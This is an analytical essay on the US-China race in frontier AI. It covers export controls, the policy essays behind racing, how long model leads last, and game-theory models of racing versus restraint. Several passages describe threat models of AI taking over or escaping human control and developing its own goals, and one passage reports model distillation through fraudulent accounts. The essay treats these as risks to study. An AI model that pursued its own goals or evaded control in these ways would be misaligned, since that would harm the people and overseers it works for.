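Nvidia soon designed chips for the Chinese market that exchanged data slowly enough to comply with US export rules. The Chinese company DeepSeek used one of these, the H800, for its V3 and R1 models, which startled American investors in January 2025. The US government had already banned sales of the H800 to China in October 2023 and tightened the rules again in 2024.

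The chip controls evidently hurt Chinese developers. In a debate reported by IT Brief New Zealand, Lindsay Gorman of the German Marshall Fund quoted DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that money had never been the company's problem, but chip bans were. The controls may also have helped Chinese developers in the longer run, because a shortage of chips gives a company a reason to use each one better. According to Phenomenal World (2025), the controls were at least as likely to have spurred Chinese innovation as to have contained it.

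### Two essays and a Manhattan Project

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a long essay that made the best-known case for racing. He expected AGI within a few years and thought the US government would take over its development by 2028. He predicted that superintelligence would follow and give its owner a decisive military advantage. He wrote that "the torch of liberty" would not survive if Xi Jinping got AGI first, and he wanted the United States to spend a trillion dollars or more on data centres and power.

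Aschenbrenner also argued that a large lead would make AI development safer. He admitted that nobody knew how to control AI much smarter than people, but said a country with a comfortable lead could give up some of it to work on that problem, while a country with a rival close behind could not. He thought that once the United States had won, it could set up an international safety regime on its own terms.

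The 2013 model partly supports this argument, because a leader that is further ahead takes more care when the teams know each other's capabilities. But halving the enmity between teams would make the leader as safe as doubling its lead would, and Aschenbrenner proposed only to increase the lead. His line about the torch of liberty suggests an enmity close to 1, the level at which a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

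Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that several things would have to go right. China would have to let the United States reach superintelligence without attacking first. The United States would then have to intimidate or disarm a nuclear power without unacceptable consequences. And its government would have to want to use the lead to work on safety, an interest they don't see in the second Trump administration. They add that an American monopoly on superintelligence could help a would-be dictator at home. Brakel (2024), in *Panda vs. Eagle*, argues from the essay's own premise that if superintelligence is a decisive weapon, a rival that sees it coming has a strong reason to strike before it arrives.

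In October 2024 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed an "entente strategy" in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. A coalition of democracies would build powerful AI quickly and keep key chips from its rivals. It would then offer a share of the benefits to countries that stopped competing with the democracies, while those that refused would face a coalition with superior, AI-enhanced armed forces. Transformer describes the offer as economic benefits in exchange for becoming a liberal democracy. If so, the Chinese Communist Party could accept only by giving up power, so it would have little reason to stop competing. Like Baruch's plan in 1946, the strategy would require the weaker side to concede first and trust the stronger side to deliver afterwards.

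In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, went further and recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. Seven years earlier, Sam Altman had told intelligence officials that China had such a project. The commission's recommendation was not binding, but it was public, and Chinese officials could read it.

### The Action Plan and a different finish line

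The Trump administration made racing official policy on 23 July 2025 with *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, which opens with the statement that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. Scott's *Beyond the Space Race* counts more than 90 policy actions in the plan. They include removing regulations, speeding up data centre construction, discouraging state laws on AI and buying more AI for the government, especially for the armed forces.

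But this was a different race from Aschenbrenner's. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, dismissed the idea of imminent AGI as a distraction. David Sacks, who then led the administration's work on AI, said winning meant the world ran on American technology rather than Chinese. A government that wants market share has a reason to sell its best chips to its rival, while one that expects AGI to decide everything should withhold them.

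Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025) reported the administration's plans to let Nvidia and AMD sell chips to China in return for 15% of the revenue. In December 2025 the administration said it would approve exports of the H200, an Nvidia chip much more powerful than those it had previously allowed. Rendall and colleagues see this as a sign that the United States has not consistently been racing. At least, it was not racing to AGI in the way the essays of 2024 had recommended.

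The administration has not settled on one view. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, interviewed in *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026), said that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said everything would be over if the United States lost AI to China. By September 2026, Trump was saying that whoever wins AI, wins.

### Whether China has the same goal

The argument that China is running a different race relies mainly on what its government has published. Its AI+ Initiative, an August 2025 national plan for using AI across the economy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. VandeHei (2026), in *Inside China's mind on AI*, sums up the plan's goal as putting AI into 90% of the economy by 2030. The 15th Five-Year Plan, published in March 2026, mentions AI 52 times, about five times as often as its predecessor, and devotes a chapter to computing power. But it commits the country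 only to "explore development paths" for AGI. China's top economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet.

China has domestic reasons for wanting AI of this sort. Its population has shrunk for four straight years, about 19% of its young people are unemployed, and its consumers spend too little to buy all that its factories make. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a congressional committee in April 2026 that China was running several AI races at once, including one for more efficient models. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* adds that shortages and government policy have pushed Chinese developers in these directions.

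Transformer also points out that the Chinese state has not gathered the country's compute into one place, a step Transformer considers necessary for a serious state effort to build AGI. However, *China Is Running a Different AI Race* (Osaji, 2026) notes that the new Five-Year Plan centralises control over where data centres are built, and the Jamestown Foundation (2025) notes that the state builds computing centres itself. Both measures would make it easier to pool chips for one enormous training run later, but neither amounts to pooling them. This test is also strange, because the US government hasn't centralised compute either, and if American companies can run an AGI race on their country's behalf, Chinese companies could do the same.

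Chinese companies have much less money to do it with. A source cited in Chan's testimony put the planned AI investment of the largest American technology companies at about $650 billion for 2026. Alibaba, one of China's biggest spenders, has said that it will go beyond a plan to spend about $50 billion over three years. That plan alone comes to roughly $17 billion a year, about a tenth of the average for the four largest American spenders. Start-ups are catching up a little. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion in all by the spring of 2026, but DeepSeek raised $7 billion in a single round that closed in June, according to Fortune (2026). (Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.)

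The evidence that China does want AGI comes mainly from its companies, and it grew stronger during 2026. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, called AGI a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal. In July 2026 the state-owned outlet Yicai reported that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had told investors he put AGI ahead of profit (The Standard, *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit*). The report relied on a leaked transcript that Bloomberg could not verify. But Liang paused his next fundraising round partly out of frustration at the reports about his comments, which suggests that he did make at least some of those comments.

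Chinese researchers have also begun to talk openly about AI that improves itself, which might lead quickly from AGI to superintelligence. *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) reports that Luo Fuli, who leads development of Xiaomi's AI model, told a state-backed technology forum in March 2026 that "self-evolution" would be the biggest trend of the coming year. By November, Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute told Thompson that Chinese firms take AGI and self-improvement more seriously than most people believe, though he called himself an outlier. He also thinks they see themselves as fast followers who can leave the hard problems of safety to the Americans.

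The Chinese government's references to AGI are harder to dismiss than they used to be. The Chinese term for AGI can also mean "general-purpose AI", and Transformer treats it as less loaded than the English one. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* argues that this reading was safe in 2017 but no longer is, because the new Five-Year Plan lists the term separately from general-purpose large models. Even so, many Chinese scientists expect AGI to come gradually, through robots that learn from the physical world, rather than suddenly through software. This may partly be because China has plenty of robots but too few good chips.

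China's leaders may also be starting to consider the possibility of an intelligence explosion. In September 2026 Beijing rejected American warnings of catastrophe as "fearmongering", according to The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), and VandeHei wrote that the regime worried most about AI turning against it. But in mid-November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theoretical journal, warned that in an intelligence explosion AI could develop its own goals and threaten human survival. Sheehan called this the strongest language on the subject to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The article did not call for slowing down, and a government that believes in an intelligence explosion could decide either to race towards it or to avoid it.

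China's effort to make its own chips fits all of these readings. A country that could no longer rely on buying from Nvidia would need its own chips whether it wanted AGI or only AI in its factories. Huawei, China's main chip designer, is still far behind Nvidia despite state support.

Several of China's leading companies are now pursuing AGI, but there is much less evidence that its government is racing the United States to superintelligence in the hope of dominating the world. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues found that China did not yet appear bent on such a race, "at any rate in public". That qualification matters because the Soviet Union publicly renounced biological weapons while making them.

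The two governments' goals are most alike in the commercial race. Osaji describes a Chinese strategy of making models that are cheap, open-weight and easy to export, so that much of the world will depend on them. Apart from the open weights, this is very close to what Sacks meant by winning.

### Who gained from the race story

Transformer argues that American companies promoted the story of a race with China because it served their interests. It gives many examples. Scale AI, which sells AI services to the armed forces, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement in January 2025 to tell Trump that America must win "the AI War". OpenAI's comments on the Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times and in every proposal, including one to loosen copyright rules on training data. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have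 required safety tests for powerful models, would let China take the lead. The governor vetoed the bill in 2024, but his main objection was that it covered only the largest models.

The argument also spread among politicians. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes Senator Ted Cruz, who said that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it rather than burden developers with European-style rules.

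In *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, Ó hÉigeartaigh goes further, calling the story that China is racing the United States to superintelligence and lasting dominance "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in Rendall et al.). This is probably true of that specific story, but Chinese writers do describe a more ordinary competition. Zhou Li wrote in *From Technological Change to Global Governance* (2026, title translated) that the contest between AI models kept escalating and that China was closing the gap with the United States.

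A claim can be true even if the person making it profits from it. Companies' interests also differ. Amodei told Axios that selling advanced chips to China would be "mortgaging our future as a country". Anthropic buys such chips and competes with the Chinese companies that want them. Nvidia, which sells them, calls the export controls misguided. Both companies say their preferred policy would help the United States win, so the fact that each stands to gain does not show which is right. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, criticises Washington's strategy but accepts that the competition with China is real.

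It is more useful to compare what advocates said with what other people could find out. Some claims do badly. Altman's Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" has never come to light. Alexandr Wang, then the head of Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States, which is hard to square with the investment figures above unless he meant only some kinds of government spending. Other claims have held up better. Aschenbrenner predicted in 2024 that the Chinese Communist Party would wake up to AGI, and the Five-Year Plan and the *Qiushi* article suggest that it has begun to. (He also founded a hedge fund that invests in chips, energy and data centres, and by May 2026 it managed more than $1.5 billion.)

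Transformer discloses its own interests. Its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophic risks. The foundation also funds the Tarbell Center, where the article's author is a resident journalist. The foundation has close links with Anthropic, and it funded CSET and RAND, two of the organisations that shaped Biden's policy, according to the article. The article is thus critical of some of its funder's other grantees, which is evidence of its independence. But people who worry about catastrophic risks from AI also tend to want regulation, and the article weakens one of the main arguments against regulation.

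The sources for the lobbying claim are also less independent than they look. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Transformer's editor co-wrote the paper on which the article is based, and Rendall and colleagues cite both that paper and *The Most Dangerous Fiction*. But most of the underlying facts, such as the advertisements and the submissions to government, are public, so anyone can check them.

### Action and reaction

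The chip controls explicitly target China and are plainly a reaction to it, and some of China's measures are plainly a response to the United States. On 3 December 2024, the day after Washington announced new controls, China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in chips and weapons. VandeHei reports that China now applies export controls to about half of 20 minerals essential for AI and related technologies. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a snowball effect, in which harsher American measures lead a cornered China to seek its own leverage, possibly over Taiwan.

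Governments can also respond to each other by easing restrictions. China suspended the minerals ban in November 2025 during a trade truce, and a month later the United States said it would approve sales of the H200 to China.

The evidence is much weaker for the development of AI itself. American companies were building data centres to compete with one another, and would probably have built most of them even if China had not existed. China has strong domestic motives for its AI plans, and it was trying to make its own chips years before 2022, though the controls made this more urgent. Some apparent reactions also had other causes. Sacks said DeepSeek's R1 showed Trump had been right to revoke Biden's executive order on AI, but Trump revoked it on the day R1 came out, so the model can't have been the reason.

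Export controls are also an unusual move in an arms race, because they were meant to hold the other side back. In Richardson's equations, they would increase China's fatigue by making each further step more expensive, but they would probably increase its grievance too. Suppose two countries each have a reaction rate of 0.5 and fatigue and grievance of 1. Their arms settle at 2 each. If one country's fatigue rises to 1.25, both arm less, with its arms settling at 1.5 and its rival's at 1.75. But if its grievance also rises to 1.5, both return to 2. Nobody has measured these quantities for AI, so we can't tell from the model whether the controls slowed the competition or intensified it.

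The Action Plan's wording may have had an effect apart from its policies. The plan came out as AI researchers and officials gathered in Shanghai for the 2025 World AI Conference. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, heard one Chinese participant there say that the plan's first line had made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails.

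## 2023 to 2026: how long a lead in frontier AI lasts

Being first to build frontier AI is worth more if the lead lasts, but so far leads have been short. Since 2023 the best Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by about two to fourteen months, depending on the date and how the gap is measured. Most estimates for 2026 fall between three and eight months. Some people think leads this short make racing pointless. Others expect leads to grow once AI does much of the AI research.

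### How test scores become months

The best-known estimates come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines a model's results on many benchmarks (standard tests) into one number. The scale is arbitrary. Epoch set it so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic, June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (OpenAI, August 2025) scores 150.

Points on such a scale mean little by themselves, so Epoch converts them into time. For each day, it takes the best Chinese model so far and finds the last day when the leading American model was no better, counting scores within one point as equal. The lag is the time since then. For example, OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and no Chinese model passed it until May 2024, by which time the lag had reached 14 months. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025 and no Chinese model had matched it by mid-December, when the lag was eight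 months.

By this method, Chinese models were an average of seven months behind the frontier from 2023 to the end of 2025, with a range of 4 to 14 months. American developers built every frontier model during that time.

The lag grows by a day every day until a follower releases a better model, then drops suddenly. An estimate made just after a Chinese release will look much better for China than one made just before. The scores are uncertain too. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, the top Chinese model at the end of 2025, scored 145.3 to o3's 146.8, but Epoch's range for Qwen3-Max is 139.8 to 153.2. The frontier rose about 28 points in the 32 months after GPT-4, so an error of three points could move an estimate by more than three months.

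### Estimates from 2026

Epoch AI's main figure for 2026 compares open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, with closed ones. This is nearly the same as comparing Chinese and American models, because most leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed. Epoch found that open-weight models were four months behind on average from January to late May. That estimate uses a lenient test, which counts an open model as caught up unless the closed one is better by more than the uncertainty in the scores. If the open model has to score higher outright, the lag is six months. The average gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, an improvement that took OpenAI more than eight months.

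*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the newest figures, which use a different index. On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from China's Moonshot, had a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

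The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, found a longer lag when it evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. CAISI treats models like students sitting an exam. Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

p = 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI fits each model's ability and each task's difficulty to the test results, on a scale where 200 extra points triple a model's odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, which multiplies the odds by about 12. GPT-5.5 should therefore solve about 93% of the tasks that DeepSeek's model has an even chance of solving. CAISI judged DeepSeek's model to be about as good as GPT-5, which was eight months old.

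CAISI is part of the US government, which wants to be ahead of China, and that is a reason to be cautious about its results. But it committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check that it was running the model properly.

### Why the estimates disagree

DeepSeek's own figures put the same model only about two months behind. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which uses an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, makes it 2.2 months. The choice of tests is probably the main reason. These are some of CAISI's results:

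| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Contest mathematics (OTIS-AIME-2025) | 97% | 100% |
| Advanced science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 90% | 96% |
| Abstract reasoning, not public (ARC-AGI-2) | 46% | 79% |
| Translating programs between languages, not public (PortBench) | 44% | 78% |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 32% | 71% |

Both models score close to full marks on mathematics and science, so those tests can no longer separate them. They are far apart on the two tests that developers could not see in advance. *How far behind are open models?* found the same pattern across 17 benchmarks, with open models about four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public benchmark, on purpose or not, so Epoch warns that its four-month figure may be too low.

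The lag seems to be longer for long tasks. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), tested GLM-5.2, a Chinese model from June 2026. It matched models four months older on short hacking tasks, but only a model nearly seven months older on a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI treats the simulated attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. Both gaps fall within a range of four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reaches a similar figure for the newer GLM-5.3.

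How Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, compares with American models depends heavily on the test. It beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, and Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026) found it significantly worse at hacking than the newest frontier models. It scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026).

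Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) instead compares models by how long a task they can manage, measured by the time a person would need. The best closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open models could. Closed models' task length was doubling every 5.5 months, and 1.74 times is about 0.8 of a doubling, so open models were about 4.4 months behind.

None of these methods includes unreleased models. Epoch and Raschka both note that American companies may have reached a given level well before they released a model that showed it. So Raschka's three months is best read as the lag in what customers can use. For difficult, unfamiliar work, six to eight months is probably a better estimate, and the lead could be longer still if unreleased models were counted.

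### How followers catch up

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a reasoning model, meaning one trained by trial and error to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI hid most of o1's reasoning from users and published little about how it had trained the model. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, 130 days later, on 20 January 2025, along with the weights and a paper on its method.

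So secrecy about the method gave OpenAI a lead of about four months. As with GPT-3, the most useful thing for rivals to learn was that the approach worked. According to the newsletter Interconnects, DeepSeek switched to reasoning models extremely quickly, faster than many American companies did. R1 is therefore a poor guide to the usual lag, since a company that commits early to the right idea can catch up sooner than one that has to match years of accumulated work.

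Open weights let other developers start from a finished model. When DeepSeek published R1, it also published a smaller model that it had made by training Alibaba's Qwen on R1's outputs. This is distillation, in which one model acquires some of another's abilities by learning from its answers. Open weights explain little of how China keeps up with the United States, because the leading American models are closed. They do more to help everyone else keep up with China. That help is limited, because a developer would also want the full recipe for the training data to build the next model, and Mozilla found that none of the 16 notable open releases it looked at included one.

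Distillation can also work on a closed model if the follower can query it. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had held over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic competes with these companies and has long argued for tighter chip controls, so it had reasons to publicise the campaigns, but it was also the only party that could see them.

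It is hard to tell how much difference the campaigns made. By Anthropic's count, MiniMax was responsible for about 13 million of the exchanges and DeepSeek for only about 150,000, yet DeepSeek was at least as strong a developer. A follower also can't distill a model until the leader offers it to customers, so distillation can shorten a lag but is not an obvious way to overtake the leader.

### The argument that there is no finish line

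The law professors Arbel and Tokson see no finish line in AI, and they conclude from this sort of catching up that a race with China isn't worth running. They add that a leader that speeds up also speeds up its followers.

Suppose that the follower always stays seven months behind. At its present pace, the leader would reach some dangerous capability in four years, and the follower would reach it seven months later. If the leader doubles its pace, it gets there in two years and the follower still arrives seven months later. The leader's lead is no longer than before, and both sides have lost two years in which they could have learned to make the technology safe. (The leader does gain something, since at twice the pace seven months is worth twice as much capability.)

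The record since 2023 gives this argument some support. American models improved greatly, and the Chinese lag stayed within the same range of months. But a steady lag doesn't show that the leader's speed caused it. Chinese companies had their own customers and reasons to improve, and might have moved nearly as fast behind a slower leader.

President Trump called R1 a "wake-up call", and Dario Amodei of Anthropic took it as a reason to tighten export controls on chips. Applying similar reasoning to R1, the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib drew the opposite lesson in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (2025), arguing that the rational American response to Chinese progress was to collaborate. A month later, in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (2025), they proposed that the two governments jointly back the world's best AI laboratory.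 Goldstein and Salib accepted that winning might bring huge rewards, but thought that a race would have serious downsides, as the nuclear arms race did.

In the prisoner's dilemma, racing alone was worth 4, mutual restraint 3 and mutual racing 2, but a state gets the 4 only while its lead lasts. Suppose a state looks five years ahead and races while its rival holds back. The rival notices at once, starts racing too and catches up after seven months. The state then gets 4 for seven months and 2 for the other 53, an average of about 2.2. That is less than the 3 from mutual restraint, so the prisoner's dilemma has turned into a trust game. Even a 14-month lead would raise the average only to about 2.5. The lead would have to last more than two and a half years before racing alone was better than mutual restraint.

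That calculation fails if something irreversible can happen during the lead. A state that could use seven months of superiority to disarm its rival wouldn't care how quickly the rival would otherwise have caught up.

It also applies better to states than to companies, which can earn a great deal from a lead of a few months. Followers do undercut the leader on price. AISI estimates that one run of its simulated network attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, though DeepSeek's model did not get as far. But according to Interconnects, the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible, and many customers pay for that. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do. Each new model therefore gives companies another chance to profit from being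 first.

### What could make a lead last

Chips are much harder to copy than published ideas, because a factory for advanced chips takes years to build. Epoch estimates that 72% of the AI compute installed since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself. Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Without foreign memory chips, its output could fall to around 1% of Nvidia's by 2028.

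China could narrow this gap in other ways. Epoch's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips by the end of 2025, roughly a third of China's compute. China also has plenty of energy, so it should have little trouble powering the chips if it gets them. An expert quoted by TIME calls energy the key input to AI where the United States is least competitive.

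The United States has about seven times as much compute as China, but so far its models are only months ahead. One reason is that a follower doesn't have to repeat all the leader's failed experiments. Another is that much of the American compute goes to serving customers instead of training new models. The American advantage in compute may therefore matter most if developers find a better use for it.

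The leading companies could also become harder to keep up with if they share less. American companies already keep some of their strongest models private, and Alibaba has offered some of its best ones, including Qwen3-Max, only as an online service. *My bets on open models, mid-2026*, also from Interconnects, suggests that closed developers could pull ahead by training directly on feedback from their users. Developers that give their weights away mostly don't see this feedback.

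But some moves have gone the other way. According to Mozilla, Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it, and a major American developer returned to releasing them. Amazon released Ergo's weights in December. Closing the weights also wouldn't be enough to stop distillation. A company would have to keep its best model from customers and lose the revenue that pays for the next one.

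### Whether a lead compounds

The most serious objection to Arbel and Tokson's argument is that future leads may not behave like past ones. If AI can do AI research, the developer with the best AI improves it fastest, and a small lead could grow into a large one.

How fast the lead would grow depends on how much more of the work the leader's AI can do than the follower's. For example, the leader's AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, might be able to do half of its research, while the follower's agents can do only a quarter.

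Suppose also that people did only what the agents couldn't. A laboratory whose agents do a share f of the work would then move 1/(1 − f) times as fast as one without agents:

- leader: 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2
- follower: 1/(1 − 0.25) = 1.33

The leader would be working 1.5 times as fast as the follower. If that ratio held for a year, the leader would do research that would take the follower 18 months, adding six months to its lead.

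The real effect would probably be smaller. Someone has to check the agents' results, and many experiments have to wait for chips no matter how quickly an agent writes the code. A follower can also rent the leader's released models for its own research, which would then speed up too.

On the other hand, research agents could make the American advantage in compute more important. If research increasingly depends on how many agents a laboratory can run, a country with seven times the compute could use its lasting lead in chips to sustain a lead in ideas, which until now has been short-lived.

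The public measures show no clear sign of a compounding lead yet. The lag at hacking had narrowed by mid-2026, and Kimi K3.1 Pro came out only 64 days behind a released American model. But a compounding lead would appear first in unreleased models that a company was using for its own research, and none of these measures includes them.

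## 2024 to 2026: which game the leading states are playing

American and Chinese companies are building frontier AI quickly, and the American government has made winning a race its official policy. But people sometimes race when it isn't in their interest, so neither fact shows that going fast is good for either country. Katja Grace, who surveys AI researchers about the future of AI, argued in Time in 2023 that one side in an ordinary arms race can at least hope to get ahead and win, whereas in AI the winner may be the AI itself. In that case, hurrying could be a mistake even for someone who cares only about winning.

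Grace compared AI developers to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get there by stepping carefully, but one person thinks of sprinting because someone else might sprint anyway and would probably be less careful. If the ice breaks, they all fall in. An onlooker who saw people running couldn't tell from that alone whether running was wise.

The best choice is harder to identify if Bob is certain to sprint, because standing still protects no one once he breaks the ice. It depends on how likely the ice is to break, how bad it would be to come second, and whether Bob would stop if the others did. Since 2024, several researchers have tried to work this out for states.

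### From a prisoner's dilemma to a trust game

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, begin with the view they want to refute. Its supporters believe that AGI is feasible soon, that whoever controls it first will gain a decisive strategic advantage, that a country's security depends on who that is, and that a rival is racing or soon will be. Those beliefs produce a prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then change one payoff at a time:

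| Outcome for one side | The case for racing | More danger | Smaller prize | Gains from cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It races and the other holds back | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| It holds back and the other races | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

They lower the value of a mutual race from 2 to 1 because they think supporters of racing underrate the danger. AI might take over, or a small group might use it to seize power. A rival might start a war to stop the project. Societies might fail to absorb one disruption after another, or hand over control to AI bit by bit. Technical work on making AI do what people intend would deal with only the risk of an AI takeover. The other dangers also require laws, treaties and institutions, which take time to build.

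A race would hurt the technical work too. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI before the next one replaces it. And a test that reveals a dangerous model is of little use if competition keeps the developer from stopping.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then lower the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, because they doubt that the winner could dominate everyone else. Finally, they raise the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5, because rivals who cooperate can research safety together, prevent misuse and reduce the risk of war.

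The numbers are meant to be read for their order, not their size, and the order changes late. After the first change, each side still does better by racing, whatever the other does, so the extra danger makes the prisoner's dilemma worse without ending it. After the second, a side gains nothing by racing against a rival that holds back, but it still loses by holding back alone. Only the last change gives it a positive reason for restraint. It should then hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that the other side will too.

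That last change is also the easiest to dispute, because it sets the value of restraint as though the two governments were already working together. A simpler change would be to count the danger of racing alone. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count the extra danger only when both sides race, but a state that raced alone could also lose control of its AI. If that risk lowered the value of racing alone to 2.5, the game would become a trust game even with mutual restraint still worth 3.

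The table also omits the possibility that human extinction would be much worse than domination by a rival. If a mutual race were worth less than 0, a state should hold back even when it is sure its rival will race.

### What a decisive weapon would imply

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and argue that this is why racing to build it is unwise.

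Like Brakel, they expect a rival to consider striking before the weapon is finished, and they see three reasons it might not. The rival might not understand what is at stake, but then it isn't racing, and there is no need to race against it. The project might stay secret, but enormous data centres are hard to hide. Or the rival might expect to win, but then the race is close and the leader has no time to spare for safety. Without better security, spies can steal the AI and erase the lead, but security that stops them gives the rival more reason to use force.

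A decisive advantage also makes people more likely to lose control of AI. To overwhelm other great powers before they could catch up or intervene, an AI would probably have to improve extremely fast, which would leave little time to learn how to control it. Katzke and Futerman, like Rendall and colleagues, also worry about dictatorship at home.

Katzke and Futerman therefore value mutual restraint at 10, racing alone at 2, a mutual race at 1 and holding back alone at 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that the other will. That is why they think even very imperfect inspections could be good enough.

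But an American who fears Chinese domination would not accept those numbers, because they make holding back while the rival races only one point worse than a mutual race. If holding back alone is worth −20 instead, a state needs to be more than 72% sure that its rival will hold back before doing so itself is the better choice. This is still a trust game, but trust is much harder to establish.

### Where the thresholds lie

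Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, calculate the payoffs from four quantities:

- The capability gap, Δ, is the leader's head start.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0, where losing is as good as winning, to 1, where the winner takes everything.
- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, C, falls on both states, whoever built it.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, stands for doubt about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence. In the formulas, a higher σ means that the leader is less sure to win.

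A state gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − W if its rival wins safely, and −C if the winner loses control. Each state either pauses or races. If a state that raced wins, there is a 15% chance that it loses control. A state that paused runs no such risk, but its caution slows it down. When both make the same choice, the leader wins with probability

P = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ))

When only one of them races, it gains 0.15 in capability on the other.

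Let q be a state's chance of winning if both make the same choice, and let B = 0.15/σ. Against a rival that pauses, the state does better by racing if

C < W(1 − q)(1 − e^(−B))/0.15 − 1

Against a rival that races, it does better by racing if

C < 0.85 × W(1 − q)(e^B − 1)/0.15 − 1

Take two states that are exactly level, with W = 1 and σ = 0.1. Then q is 0.5 and B is 1.5, and the two thresholds are 1.59 and 8.86. These are the payoffs for three values of C:

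| Outcome for one side | C = 1 | C = 3 | C = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It races and the other pauses | 0.57 | 0.33 | −0.53 |
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Both race | 0.28 | −0.03 | −1.08 |
| It pauses and the other races | 0.06 | −0.19 | −1.04 |

At a cost of 1 this is a prisoner's dilemma, and both race. At 3 it is a trust game, in which a state should pause if it thinks there is more than a 48% chance that the other will. At 10 each state should pause whatever the other does. (A cost of 3 means that the step from being dominated to losing control is three times as large as the step from winning to being dominated.)

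A fourth outcome, in which only the follower races, requires one state to be ahead. If the leader's head start is 0.2, it has an 88% chance of winning when both make the same choice. At a cost between 1.35 and 3.56, the leader pauses because it will probably win anyway and would gain little from the risk. The follower races because this raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. Both race if the cost is lower, and both pause if it is higher.

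The country that is ahead has less reason to race, yet the United States is ahead and its government talks about racing much more than China's does. American officials may think that losing control would do little harm or that their lead is small, or they may be misjudging their own interests.

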